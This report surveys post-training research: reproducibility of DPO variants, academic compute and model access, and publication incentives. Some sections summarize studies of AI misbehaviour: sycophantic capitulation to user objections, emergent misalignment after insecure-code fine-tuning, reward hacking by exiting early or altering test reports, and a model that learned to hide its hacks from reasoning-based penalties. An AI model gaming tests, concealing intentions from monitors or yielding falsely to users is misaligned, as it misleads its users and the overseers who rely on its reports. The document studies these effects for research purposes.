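Ai2 published Olmo 3's data and its models from each stage, so other researchers could look for effects that Ai2 had not reported. Researchers at Stanford and Columbia did this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). They tested Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, and objected to each answer with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. After DPO this rose to 32%, and the later reinforcement learning did not bring it back down.

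The researchers then retrained the SFT model on parts of the preference data. The delta pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 had less than half the effect of the full dataset. When they swapped the labels on the delta pairs, making the 0.6B model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The researchers found no case in the data of a model giving in to an objection, the sycophantic behavior they were measuring, and only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn. But Qwen 3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B, and DPO seems to have passed that difference on to the trained model through thousands of ordinary answers. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Six other preference losses, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, had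 at least as strong an effect as DPO, so switching to one of them would not have helped.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why relying on one pair of models is risky. Suppose a harmless feature, such as the use of headings, appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and $p_r$ of the smaller model's. If the two models write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature identifies the preferred answer with accuracy

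$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\left|p_c-p_r\right|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time without using any information about quality. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. With a varied pool of models, the feature appears in the preferred answer in some pairs and in the rejected one in others, so much of the bias cancels.

Their re-test also casts doubt on the size of the original gains. They trained a 1B OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, and then on the same prompts with answers from single pairs of models. The original data raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Geng and colleagues had found that their pairs did slightly better than the original data for OLMo 2 7B, averaging 55.0% against 54.8%.

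The choice of pairs may explain some of this. Geng and colleagues had already found that training their 8B model to prefer a 72B model's answers over a 14B or 32B model's made it worse, possibly because both answers were much better than its own. Two of the pairs in the re-test, 32B over 7B and 27B over 9B, likewise gave a 1B model two answers much better than its own. But Curci and colleagues also got poor results from Qwen 3 4B over 0.6B when they trained six other models, so the choice of pairs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Delta learning works for some combinations of student and teachers, but researchers can't yet predict which ones.

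### Emergent misalignment

University researchers can sometimes work on large models directly, because some companies let customers fine-tune them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

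The controls made the result convincing. Secure code had no such effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the examples mattered as well as the code. However, the rate depended on the questions and was closer to 6% on a broader set that the team had chosen in advance.

Betley's team observed this behavior directly in a frontier developer's model, so they didn't have to extrapolate from other models. But they could measure the behavior without being able to find its cause, because customers of a fine-tuning service can't see the model's weights or internal activity.

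In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more broadly. They reproduced the effect by training models on several kinds of bad advice, and also by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many individual features, they found a feature associated with toxic characters in text. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. Training misaligned models on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior.

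Other academics have since produced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, so groups without access to OpenAI's models can study it too. This case has the strongest support of those here, because critics and developers tested it on different models with different data. However, it is easier to show that an effect exists, as this case does, than to show that one method beats another by three points.

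Researchers at Anthropic later asked whether misalignment can arise without deliberately bad examples. They reported that models that learned to cheat on the company's own programming tasks went on to behave badly in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt by others to reproduce this result. Its programming tasks allow the same cheats as Anthropic's, such as ending the program before the tests can fail or altering the test report to show that every test passed. The code is public, so a third group can repeat the attempt even though Anthropic's tasks are private.

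### A penalty on written reasoning

Some findings begin inside a company. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a mistake at Google involving a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The penalty had accidentally been sensitive to what a model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could avoid some of it by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

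Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

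If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. That drop is much smaller than 61%, so the two measures are not interchangeable, and the model may have used fewer telltale words even in the cases that Google still counted as open.

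Google concluded that developers should not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The comparison run supports this, and OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025, when a model penalized for describing its hacks learned to hide its intentions and kept hacking. But Google describes its run as small and not part of any production model, so the finding is not evidence about a frontier-scale run, even though it comes from a developer.

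Nobody outside Google can check the figures directly, because that would require the starting model, the tasks, the penalty and the rules for deciding what counts as a silent hack. Public disclosures about Gemini cover other kinds of information. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* credits the company for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Google also chooses which of its accidents to describe, so readers can't infer much from a single published case about how often they happen.

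But outsiders can test the general claim. A university group could take an open model and programming tasks that allow cheating, penalize any mention of cheating in half of the runs, and count how often the model cheats without saying so in each half. A clear increase in the penalized half would support Google's explanation, though not its percentages. If there were no increase, the model or the tasks might explain the difference from Google's result. With Olmo 3, by contrast, Blank and colleagues could start from the same models that Ai2 had trained and find which part of the data was responsible.

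### The trials that nobody published

People remember DPO and delta learning because developers adopted them. The number of adopted methods is roughly public, but estimating how often academic methods work at scale also requires knowing how many developers tried, which is not public. Three adopted methods would mean a 50% success rate if developers had tried six, but 3% if they had tried 100.

Developers do report some failures. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes unsuccessful attempts to use reward models that score each step of the reasoning, and to use a tree search like those in game-playing programs. *Olmo 3* mentions that special treatment of overlong answers brought no consistent gain, and that rewards for solving puzzles or controlling answer length did not help. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that his team at Hugging Face tried and failed to train one model on preferences collected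 for another model's answers.

It is hard to interpret a brief note about a failure without knowing how much effort went into the trial. In the summer of 2023, a team that tried DPO with the usual learning rate would probably have recorded a failure too. Adoption also depends on how well a method suits a company's software and whether its inventors work there. When a published recipe omits a method, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer tested it properly, gave up early or never tried it.

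## Surveys of university computing power and model access

A developer with thousands of GPUs can test an academic method at full scale without publishing the result. University groups have good reason to publish such a test but rarely have the hardware to run it. Several teams have measured this gap in hardware. Universities now build almost none of the largest models, but the typical group has enough GPUs for careful experiments on small ones.

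### Who builds models and who studies them

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) sorted 650 notable models by who built them. They counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with no academic members built about 81% of them.

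Newer figures are even lower. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

These counts cover new models, but post-training research starts from weights that somebody else has released. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected about 6,500 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 36% dealt with fine-tuning or other adaptation of an existing model. About three quarters of all the papers had a senior author at a university, so academics write most of the papers about these models even though they could not have built them.

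### Four GPUs for a few days

In April 2024, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their hardware. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Of the respondents, 85% had no cloud budget, and 41% said their cluster could not spread one job over several machines. The sample was small and recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people frustrated with their hardware may have been more likely to respond.

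Later counts agree with the survey. Hao's team found a median of four GPUs per paper. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) searched 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two, 52% three to eight, and 12% nine or more. The GPUs themselves have become more powerful. The median paper's hardware could perform 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, the equivalent of four A100s.

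Both counts depend on what researchers choose to disclose. About half of the 2025 papers gave both the GPU model and the number. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their first authors' accounts, 46% of the first authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% reported using fewer. The number of GPUs is also a poor guide to how many seeds a group could have run, since that depends on how long the group had them.

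Memory explains why academic experiments so often stop below ten billion parameters. Training all the weights of a model with $N$ parameters, using the common Adam optimizer and 16-bit arithmetic, takes roughly

$$(2+2+12)\,N = 16N \text{ bytes}$$

Training all of a model's weights takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, with two for the weight itself, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer state. A 7B model therefore needs about 112 GB, or two GPUs with 80 GB each. Four such GPUs can hold at most 20 billion parameters, before counting the memory needed to process the training text. A 70B model needs 1,120 GB, which is more than a machine with eight of these GPUs can hold, so a group whose cluster can't connect several machines needs another training method.

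LoRA reduces the GPU memory needed for training because the frozen weights need only two bytes each, or 140 GB for a 70B model. Moving some of the data to the computer's ordinary memory also saves GPU memory, but it slows training. Khandelwal and colleagues timed many combinations of such techniques and found that the best ones trained models 4.3 times faster on average than the default settings. They estimated that four A100s could repeat the pretraining of Pythia-1B in 18 days. The original run used 64 GPUs for three days, so the better settings cut the total from 192 GPU-days to 72. These figures come from timing a few training steps and extrapolating.

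Li's study used only LoRA to compare methods at 7B because full fine-tuning did not fit on the available hardware. Li lists eight 80 GB H100s but gave most runs a single GPU. By the memory formula, one GPU is too small to fully fine-tune a 7B model, but two to four would probably have been enough, and the software could already divide a run among several. Scheduling, rather than a shortage of GPUs, may therefore have prevented full fine-tuning at 7B.

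### The price of evidence

Two 2026 papers report how much GPU time their experiments took. *CERO*, which proposes a way to decide how many answers a model should write for each prompt, reports that a plain GRPO run on a 7B model took 32 GPU-hours. *Vector Policy Optimization*, which trains models to give more varied answers, lists about 1,850 GPU-hours for the experiments in the paper and about 4,500 for the whole project, including preliminary and failed runs.

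The table puts them next to three studies from earlier sections, at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Study | Computing | Approximate cost | What the budget can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CERO*, one GRPO run at 7B | 32 GPU-hours | $95 | Whether the method trains at all |
| Li | 235 GPU-hours, about 240 runs | $705 | Whether losses differ by many points on a small model |
| *Vector Policy Optimization* | 4,500 GPU-hours | $13,500 | Whether a new method shows large gains on several tasks |
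| Spangher and colleagues | More than 30,000 TPU-hours, over 3,500 runs | – | Which of many algorithms do well on a 2B model after a modest search |
| Khatri and colleagues | More than 400,000 GPU-hours | $1.2 million | Whether an early lead survives long training |

TPUs are Google's own AI processors. Spangher and colleagues withheld the details of their hardware, so their hours have no clear price.

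A group running four GPUs constantly for 123 days, the median project length in Hao's survey, would have about 11,800 GPU-hours. That is more than twice the total used for *Vector Policy Optimization*, but less than the 16,000 GPU-hours needed for a single run of the kind Khatri's team used to test its recipe. The full scaling study would take four GPUs over 11 years. Its largest run is not unusual for a developer. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, just 3.75% of what it used to pretrain the model.

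A reliable comparison at 7B is feasible, though. Training *CERO* and plain GRPO with ten seeds each would take about 632 GPU-hours, or just under a week on four GPUs. If training runs vary by one point, the upper end of what Zheng's team measured at 7B, ten seeds per method are enough to detect a gain of about 1.3 points with 80% power.

How groups divide their computing time therefore matters as well as how much they have. The main experiment in *Vector Policy Optimization* compares six methods on four tasks in 24 runs, which leaves one run for each combination. Repeating each run with four more seeds would have taken about 1,400 GPU-hours, while the project used about 2,650 on preliminary and failed runs. Some such runs are unavoidable in developing a new method, but a project of this size has enough computing time for repeated runs if its authors plan for them.

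The $3 price also overstates the cost for groups that own their machines. Khandelwal's team estimated that a machine with eight A100s costs under $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. With constant use over those five years, owning costs about $0.57 per GPU-hour and renting costs $1.86, not counting the owner's electricity and staff. But users of owned machines often need them at the same time. One respondent waited up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

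### Public computing programs

Groups without enough hardware can apply for time on shared machines. In the United States, the main program for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computing from public bodies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was to end in January 2026, but is now becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for an operations center led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money pays for running and coordinating the program, not for research or new machines, according to the entry for *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* in the grants directory GrantExec.

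The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. An older NSF program, ACCESS, offers time on academic supercomputers and has reached more than 2,000 institutions. It approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through a competitive review. Its current funding ends in 2027.

These programs mostly help universities that already do a lot of research. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up 71% of users of the national resources and used about three quarters of the computing time. Grants have also become harder to get, with the share of proposals funded by NSF falling from 26% to 19% in fiscal year 2025.

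Some universities and countries have built their own clusters. Carnegie Mellon's Orchard cluster supplied part of the computing for *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to scale reinforcement learning. A respondent to Khandelwal's survey mentioned a plan for Swiss universities to share H100s, and the survey team checked and put the number at 10,000. A group that could use 1% of them could finish a run of 16,000 GPU-hours in a week.

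### From winning access to using it

Researchers also need access to commercial models, for instance to use as judges, and companies give some researchers free credits or accounts. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, asked whether researchers who win this access can use it, since their university may have to approve the tool first. Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between receiving the award and having permission to do the intended work.

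Lavinda, a chemist, examined the public terms of 15 access programs on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met fixed criteria, such as being open to new applicants. AI companies run six of the ten, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. The others are NAIRR, two university programs and one run by a consortium in Connecticut. Each program's terms were classified in two separate AI-assisted readings.

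Of the ten programs, nine stated who could apply. Six did not state how long access lasts, and seven published no measure of whether recipients used their access or what resulted from it. In eight or nine, depending on the reading, the terms did not show that a recipient could start the intended work without further action by the university. The readings turned up only three hidden requirements for universities across all the programs, fewer than Lavinda had expected.

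The second part of the study follows one award at a US university, a workspace with 25 accounts for a scientific team. Lavinda was also the applicant. University policy required staff to contact the technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda contacted the department and asked to use the accounts only with public or unrestricted information. The system opened a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive reply.

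This case shows that such a delay can happen, but not how often. Eighteen days is a short wait for a university office. In the survey of programs, the figure of eight or nine is the least reliable, because it includes unclear cases and the two readings agreed on only five of the ten programs. The finding that durations are missing is more reliable, since both readings agreed on it for every program. It matters for post-training because a group that plans to score its models with a commercial judge needs to know that its access will last until the final evaluation. OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4.1, so even a few weeks of waiting for approval would use up much of that time.

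The count of 900 teams in the NAIRR pilot is similarly limited because it measures how many teams and educators the program supported, not how many finished an experiment they could not have run otherwise.

### Hosted fine-tuning and open checkpoints

A hosted fine-tuning service lets researchers train a larger model without having the hardware themselves. They upload training examples and choose a few settings, and the company trains the model on its own machines. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o this way. The approach suits questions about data, such as what a model learns from insecure code. It is much less useful for comparing DPO with a new loss, because researchers can normally use only the training methods that the company has built in. They can also repeat an experiment only while the company still offers the same starting model.

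Fully open models have neither restriction. With Olmo 3, a group can start from the SFT version and train only the stage it wants to study, as Blank and colleagues did when they retrained it on parts of the DPO data. Memory still limits the size of the model a group can train. DPO with full fine-tuning needs about 18 bytes per parameter, counting the frozen reference model. The 7B version of Olmo 3 takes 126 GB and fits on two GPUs, but the 32B version takes 576 GB and needs all eight GPUs of a large machine.

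Small groups can also run several training stages in a row. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes a company's full sequence of further pretraining, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on one machine with eight 40 GB A100s. An academic group could use a similar set-up to check whether the gain from a new preference loss persists after later reinforcement learning. With Olmo 3 32B, a 9.5-point gain in AlpacaEval 2 win rate did not persist after that stage.

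### AI agents as replicators

At academic scale, people's time often costs more than GPUs. The median project in Hao's survey took four people about four months, while Li's 240 runs cost $705 in computing. AI agents could therefore make re-tests far cheaper if they can do the engineering.

They largely can. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers, which includes installing the software and analyzing the output. The best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, according to *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary of progress in the area. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model by itself from a fairly vague prompt. Developers have also started to write software with agents in mind. oxRL, the framework from Li's study, is compact enough for a coding agent to work with, according to its package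 description.

But an agent that reruns the original code also repeats any mistakes in it. Before Li fixed the seed bug, an agent could have trained the same model with several seeds, obtained identical copies, and correctly reported that it had reproduced the published score. The re-test would have been useful only if someone had suspected that the runs were too similar.

Agents have done worst at research judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second set of agents failed in similar ways.

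The experiment did not test replication, which is easier because the question and method are already published. But a fair replication needs well-tuned models, and agents may tune them poorly. *AI R&D Automation* reports that the best agents of early 2026 achieved about half of the human improvement on PostTrainBench, which compares models post-trained by agents with versions tuned by people. An agent that tuned a baseline this poorly would repeat the unfair comparisons that replication is supposed to expose.

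Researchers can sensibly fix the methods, tuning budget, number of seeds and test in advance, then have agents carry out the runs. Simple checks can catch some known failures. For example, runs with different seeds should produce different weights, and the starting model should score about as well as its developer reported. Using agents doesn't change the GPU time needed, so the ten-seed comparison of *CERO* and GRPO would still occupy four GPUs for most of a week.

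## Publication incentives and the methods that look effective

Researchers seldom write a paper about a new loss that did worse than DPO, so the published results are mostly those in which the errors from single runs and badly tuned baselines favored the new method. Readers therefore can't average out these errors over several papers, as they could if the errors were equally likely to help or hurt a new method.

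### How honest teams produce a false winner

Suppose 20 teams each invent a DPO variant, and every variant is exactly as good as DPO. Each team trains one model with DPO and one with its variant, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma=2$ points. With $k$ seeds per method, the largest of the 20 apparent gains averages

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{best gain}\right] = 1.87\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

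The factor 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\sqrt{2/k}$ appears because both averages in the comparison are noisy. With one seed, the luckiest team sees a gain of 5.3 points on average, even though it ran a fair experiment and reported the number it got.

If teams write a paper only when the gain exceeds three points, about three of the 20 will write one, and their average gain will be 4.5 points. The rest will move on to other ideas without publishing their results.

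Running more seeds reduces this effect. A poorly tuned baseline is a separate problem because it adds the same amount to every team's gain. The table shows the average best gain when DPO is well tuned and when poor tuning lowers its score by three points.

| Seeds per method | DPO well tuned | DPO three points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 points | 8.3 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 5.4 points |
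| 20 | 1.2 points | 4.2 points |

More seeds can make a badly tuned comparison more misleading. With 20 seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points, so a three-point gap caused by poor tuning looks highly significant.

Now suppose two of the 20 variants improve on a well-tuned DPO, by two points each. With one seed and the same three-point threshold, the teams write an average of 3.3 papers, and 22% of those papers describe a variant that works. With five seeds, the share rises to 73%, but the average number of papers falls to 0.6. Careful teams could lower their threshold and publish more of the real gains, but their two-point gains would compete for attention with the five-point gains that less careful teams report.

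A single team can produce the same effect. If it tries 20 useless versions of its method against one DPO run, the best version will appear to win by 3.7 points on average. All these figures scale with the variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues measured a standard deviation of one point at the upper end for 7B models. At that level, the best of 20 teams would still see a gain of 2.6 points, as large as many published leads.

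### Three papers and their baselines

Three papers on DPO variants illustrate how differently researchers treat the methods they compare against, but three papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, propose a method (TPO) that uses three answers to each prompt. The model learns to imitate the best answer and to prefer the second to the third, in a single stage:

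$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{gold}}\mid x)$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{gold}}$ is the best answer and $\alpha$ sets the weight of imitation. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies SimPO by removing $\beta$. Its loss for one pair is $\max(0,\gamma-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is SimPO's difference in average log-probability per token. A pair stops influencing training once $\Delta$ reaches the margin $\gamma$. MixDPO (Pang and colleagues) applies DPO to pairs with a clear difference in quality, then SFT to the preferred answers in the ambiguous pairs.

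| Experiment | Baselines | Lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| TPO, Llama-3-8B base model, 10,000 examples | Tuned | 15.5 points over DPO on GSM8K |
| TPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Copied | 22.7 to 23.7 points over DPO on GSM8K |
| RePO, four instruction-tuned settings | Tuned | 0.2 to 2.9 points over the best rival on AlpacaEval 2 |
| MixDPO, Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback | Mostly copied | 5 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 |
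| MixDPO, Llama-3-8B on Argilla-7k | Tuned | 2.2 points over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 |

"Copied" means that the researchers used models that Meng and colleagues had released with SimPO. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

Saeidi and colleagues write that they thoroughly tuned every baseline. That fits their experiments on base models, where they searched over learning rates and batch sizes. But in their experiments on the instruction-tuned model, they evaluated the released models and took the competing methods' GSM8K scores from Meng and colleagues' paper.

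The TPO paper's own follow-up experiment shows that TPO's lead over DPO on the base model depended heavily on the SFT stage before DPO. With 10,000 examples, TPO scored 52.2% on GSM8K and DPO scored 36.7%. When DPO started from an SFT model trained on 20,000 examples instead of 10,000, it reached 49.8%. That cut the gap from 15.5 points to 2.4, which is within sampling error on 1,319 problems. With an SFT model trained on 40,000 examples, DPO reached only 46.8%. The results still support the claim that TPO needs less data.

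*RePO* lists 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to search for SimPO, its main rival, and only four values of $\gamma$ for RePO. But the $\beta$ values stop at 8, while another experiment in the paper found that SimPO kept improving up to 10, where it performed about as well as RePO. Wu and colleagues also write that they used 10 in all SimPO experiments unless stated otherwise, so it is unclear which value produced the SimPO scores in the main comparison. Their claim that RePO matches SimPO with one fewer setting to tune is better supported than their claim that it outperforms SimPO. Not all of the paper's errors favor RePO, since its discussion of GSM8K describes RePO's 66.5% as lower than SimPO's score, which was 50.7%.

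Pang and colleagues tested several learning rates for MixDPO on each base model and three thresholds for calling a pair ambiguous. At their chosen threshold, MixDPO scored 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for the released DPO model. At the other two thresholds, it scored 6.5% and 3.8%, both below DPO. They write that MixDPO consistently outperforms the baselines on three benchmarks, but on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B it scored 16.6% and DPO scored 20.4%. On the smaller Argilla-7k dataset, they tried the same five learning rates for all four methods, and MixDPO led the best rival by 2.2 points. The dataset also changed, so the tuning may not fully explain the smaller lead.

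Reusing another team's released models as baselines makes papers easier to compare, and it protects researchers from the accusation that they trained a rival method badly. But it also carries over any weakness in the original training. The baselines for MixDPO include Meng and colleagues' IPO model for Mistral-7B, which reached less than half the win rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues later got from IPO.

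Cost only partly excuses not retraining the copied baselines. Pang and colleagues report that one training run on the full dataset takes about 40 minutes on eight H100 processors. At that rate, retraining the eight copied baselines for Llama-3-8B at five learning rates each would take about 213 GPU-hours, or about $640 at $3 per GPU-hour, plus the cost of judging 40 models.

### Older fields that went through the same re-tests

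Other areas of machine learning had years of reported progress before anyone checked it systematically. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed so much that a reader would have taken them for two different algorithms. They also found that public implementations of the same algorithm could perform very differently.

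*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared losses for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images that fool a second. Researchers had proposed many new losses, but with enough tuning and restarts, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. A team with a small tuning budget could still have found a clear winner, because good settings were easier to find for some losses than for others.

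The closest precedent for DPO variants is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Its losses also compare examples, and papers had reported large gains over methods more than a decade old. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-tested the losses in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), using the same network for every loss and tuning each one on data separate from the test set. The newer losses were at best slightly better than the old ones. Some earlier papers had given the new loss a stronger network than the losses it was compared with, and some had used test scores to decide when to stop training.

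In the last two cases, researchers credited the loss function with gains that came from tuning, a better network or the test set. The controlled comparisons so far suggest that DPO variants are no exception.

These corrections can take years. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a 2021 study that re-examined more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old. Agarwal and colleagues, who conducted the study, concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements they had seemed.

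### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Researchers can also choose the test, and an alignment paper needs to show a higher score. If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general ability, almost any improvement in training can look like progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) named this problem.

"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) gave each of several dozen models a capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. The score was the first principal component of the test results, which is the weighted average that captures the most variation between models. TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, both common in papers on preference optimization, correlated closely with it, while tests of social bias did not. The paper recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks report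 this correlation.

A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. More capable models may really give fewer false answers, and users benefit whatever the cause. The criticism is that if ordinary progress will raise a score anyway, a safety researcher who raises it has added little.

A correlation across models also doesn't show what one training method does to one model. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the released SimPO version of Llama-3-8B scored 59.4% on TruthfulQA, up from 45.2% after SFT, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 63.1%. General knowledge can't explain that gain, but greater honesty may not either, since some versions of UltraFeedback contain prompts from TruthfulQA. To credit a method with improving safety, researchers would have to compare the trained model with a control model of the same general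 ability, using questions absent from the training data.

### More papers for the same reviewers

Researchers write most post-training papers for one of three large conferences: NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a roughly tenfold increase in less than a decade. ICLR 2027 received 60,000, according to Hiemstra (2026), who shared another researcher's count on Mastodon. That would be more than in all its previous years combined.

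Selection gets stronger as the field grows. If 200 teams instead of 20 each test a useless variant with one seed, the best apparent gain rises from 5.3 to 7.8 points, and about 29 of the 200 teams see a gain of more than three points.

Reviewers are poorly placed to catch such cases because they have only a few weeks and rarely rerun experiments. To measure how consistent their decisions are, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees in 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of the submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. New rules for reviewers may not help much. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports on a study of ICML's policies on reviewers' use of language models, which found score differences of just 0.002 points across 24,661 submissions.

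When decisions are this noisy, an author can improve the odds of an acceptance by submitting more papers and putting less work into each. This is an inference about motives, because the NeurIPS experiment measured disagreement between committees and not how authors respond to it. The experiment also didn't measure whether reviewers prefer positive results.

The number of preprints has grown as well. arXiv, the server where most machine learning papers first appear, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Its AI category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026 (Avasthi, 2026). On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools.

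In October, submissions rose again to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3% a month. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed them. The cap is also easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

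Avasthi, a scientist, objects that the cap ties the amount of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have instead of to how much research is being done. Rejected submissions also count toward the limit. A cap could also make selective publication worse, because a researcher with three finished studies and two submissions left is more likely to hold back the one that found no improvement.

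### Replications and refutations

Direct evidence on replication in machine learning is scarce. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff reported that he tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. Those papers predate modern post-training, and one person's failure to reproduce a result doesn't prove it wrong.

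Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences lack a good way to correct papers after accepting them. Conferences generally can't force authors to withdraw a flawed paper or attach a correction to it. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks their claims. In one case, a researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten a standard one only because the standard one was badly tuned. He reported this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it because he thought the research community would not value one.

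Another of their examples concerns post-training. A 2020 OpenAI paper on learning to summarize gave a formula for how far best-of-$n$ sampling moves a model from its starting point:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Later studies, including Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimization, relied on this formula, but it turned out to give only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of 16 changes nothing and the true divergence is zero, but the formula gives 1.84. The error is probably small for long answers, which a model rarely repeats word for word. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no study that has checked how using the correct value would change the original results.

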